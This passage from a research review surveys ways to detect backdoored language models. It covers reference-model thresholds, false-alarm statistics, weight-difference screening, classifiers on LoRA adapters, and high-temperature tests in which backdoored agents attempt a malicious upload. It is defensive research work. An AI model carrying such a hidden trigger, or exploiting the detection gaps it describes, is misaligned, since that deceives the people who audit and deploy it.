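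The auditor could set a higher threshold by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above the mean would give a false alarm rate of 1%. But five models give only rough estimates of both, and using those estimates would raise the rate to about 5%. To get 1%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 4.1 standard deviations. This still assumes that the bell curve fits extreme scores, which five models are too few to check.

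| Study | What it judges | How it sets the threshold | False alarms | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Inputs | Range of values in ordinary traffic | 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary inputs | 8 billion weights |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Models | Cutoffs based on one honest model per size | Not measured | 8 billion |
| Khilar | Models | Highest score among honest models kept aside for this purpose | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after a correction | 0.5 billion |
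| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Neither; it ranks words | None | Not measured | 4 billion |

Only the input monitor has a well-measured false alarm rate, because ordinary inputs are easy to collect. Khilar's two false alarms came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The two models scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

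But with zero false alarms in six models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The two errors also show that clean models are a fair comparison only if they were trained similarly to the suspect model. Otherwise, the 1/(n + 1) calculation doesn't apply, however many models the auditor has.

Training 99 clean models takes a manageable amount of computing time, at least for small models. Pallakonda and colleagues estimate that their 161 training runs on a 4-billion-weight model took at most 270 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 99 runs would take about 170 hours. A company that hosts models could do this once for each popular base model, varying the training settings across the usual range.

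It could also use fine-tunes that already exist. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B in July 2025. However, nobody has established that these are all clean, and a few backdoored models among them would raise the threshold and make other backdoored models harder to detect.

### Screening without a reference

Some methods examine a model's weights without a reference to compare them with. In *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built a detector for models in which someone had directly edited a few neurons. Without a clean reference, the detector flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones.

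The detector could be useful as a first filter. But among the 10,000 models in the earlier example, it would flag about nine of the 10 backdoored models and 969 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct. The result also covers only one kind of edit, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work on backdoors from poisoned training data, which change many more weights.

Other screening methods train a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models. Khilar reviews several that examine LoRA adapters and separate the two groups perfectly in some tests. The auditor doesn't need a clean version of the suspect model, but training the classifier requires a large labelled collection of examples. One method used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

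These classifiers may not work on larger models. Researchers often measure them by the chance that they score a backdoored model higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. According to Khilar, one detector's result fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and its thresholds didn't transfer between the two sizes. Khilar also reports that TrojAI, the US government programme, found weight analysis most effective on smaller models and when reference models were available.

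An auditor who can safely run the suspect model can also test it without a reference. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their agents ordinary requests, without the trigger, at raised temperatures, which make a model choose its words more randomly. At the highest temperature, the backdoored agents attempted the malicious upload in 2.1% to 4.1% of cases. The agents without the backdoor never attempted it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. However, the researchers searched the outputs for a command they already knew. An auditor would need a more general way to recognise suspicious commands, and the researchers haven't tested one with this method.

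Zeng and colleagues' detector doesn't need a base model, but they recommend using one where it is available. They note that fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while the kind of backdoor they study changes a few rows or columns by a lot. An auditor can calculate the length of every row and column of ΔW, the audited weights minus the base weights, and examine any that are far longer than the rest. If someone edited a published model and changed nothing else, ΔW is zero everywhere except at the edit, so subtraction alone finds it.
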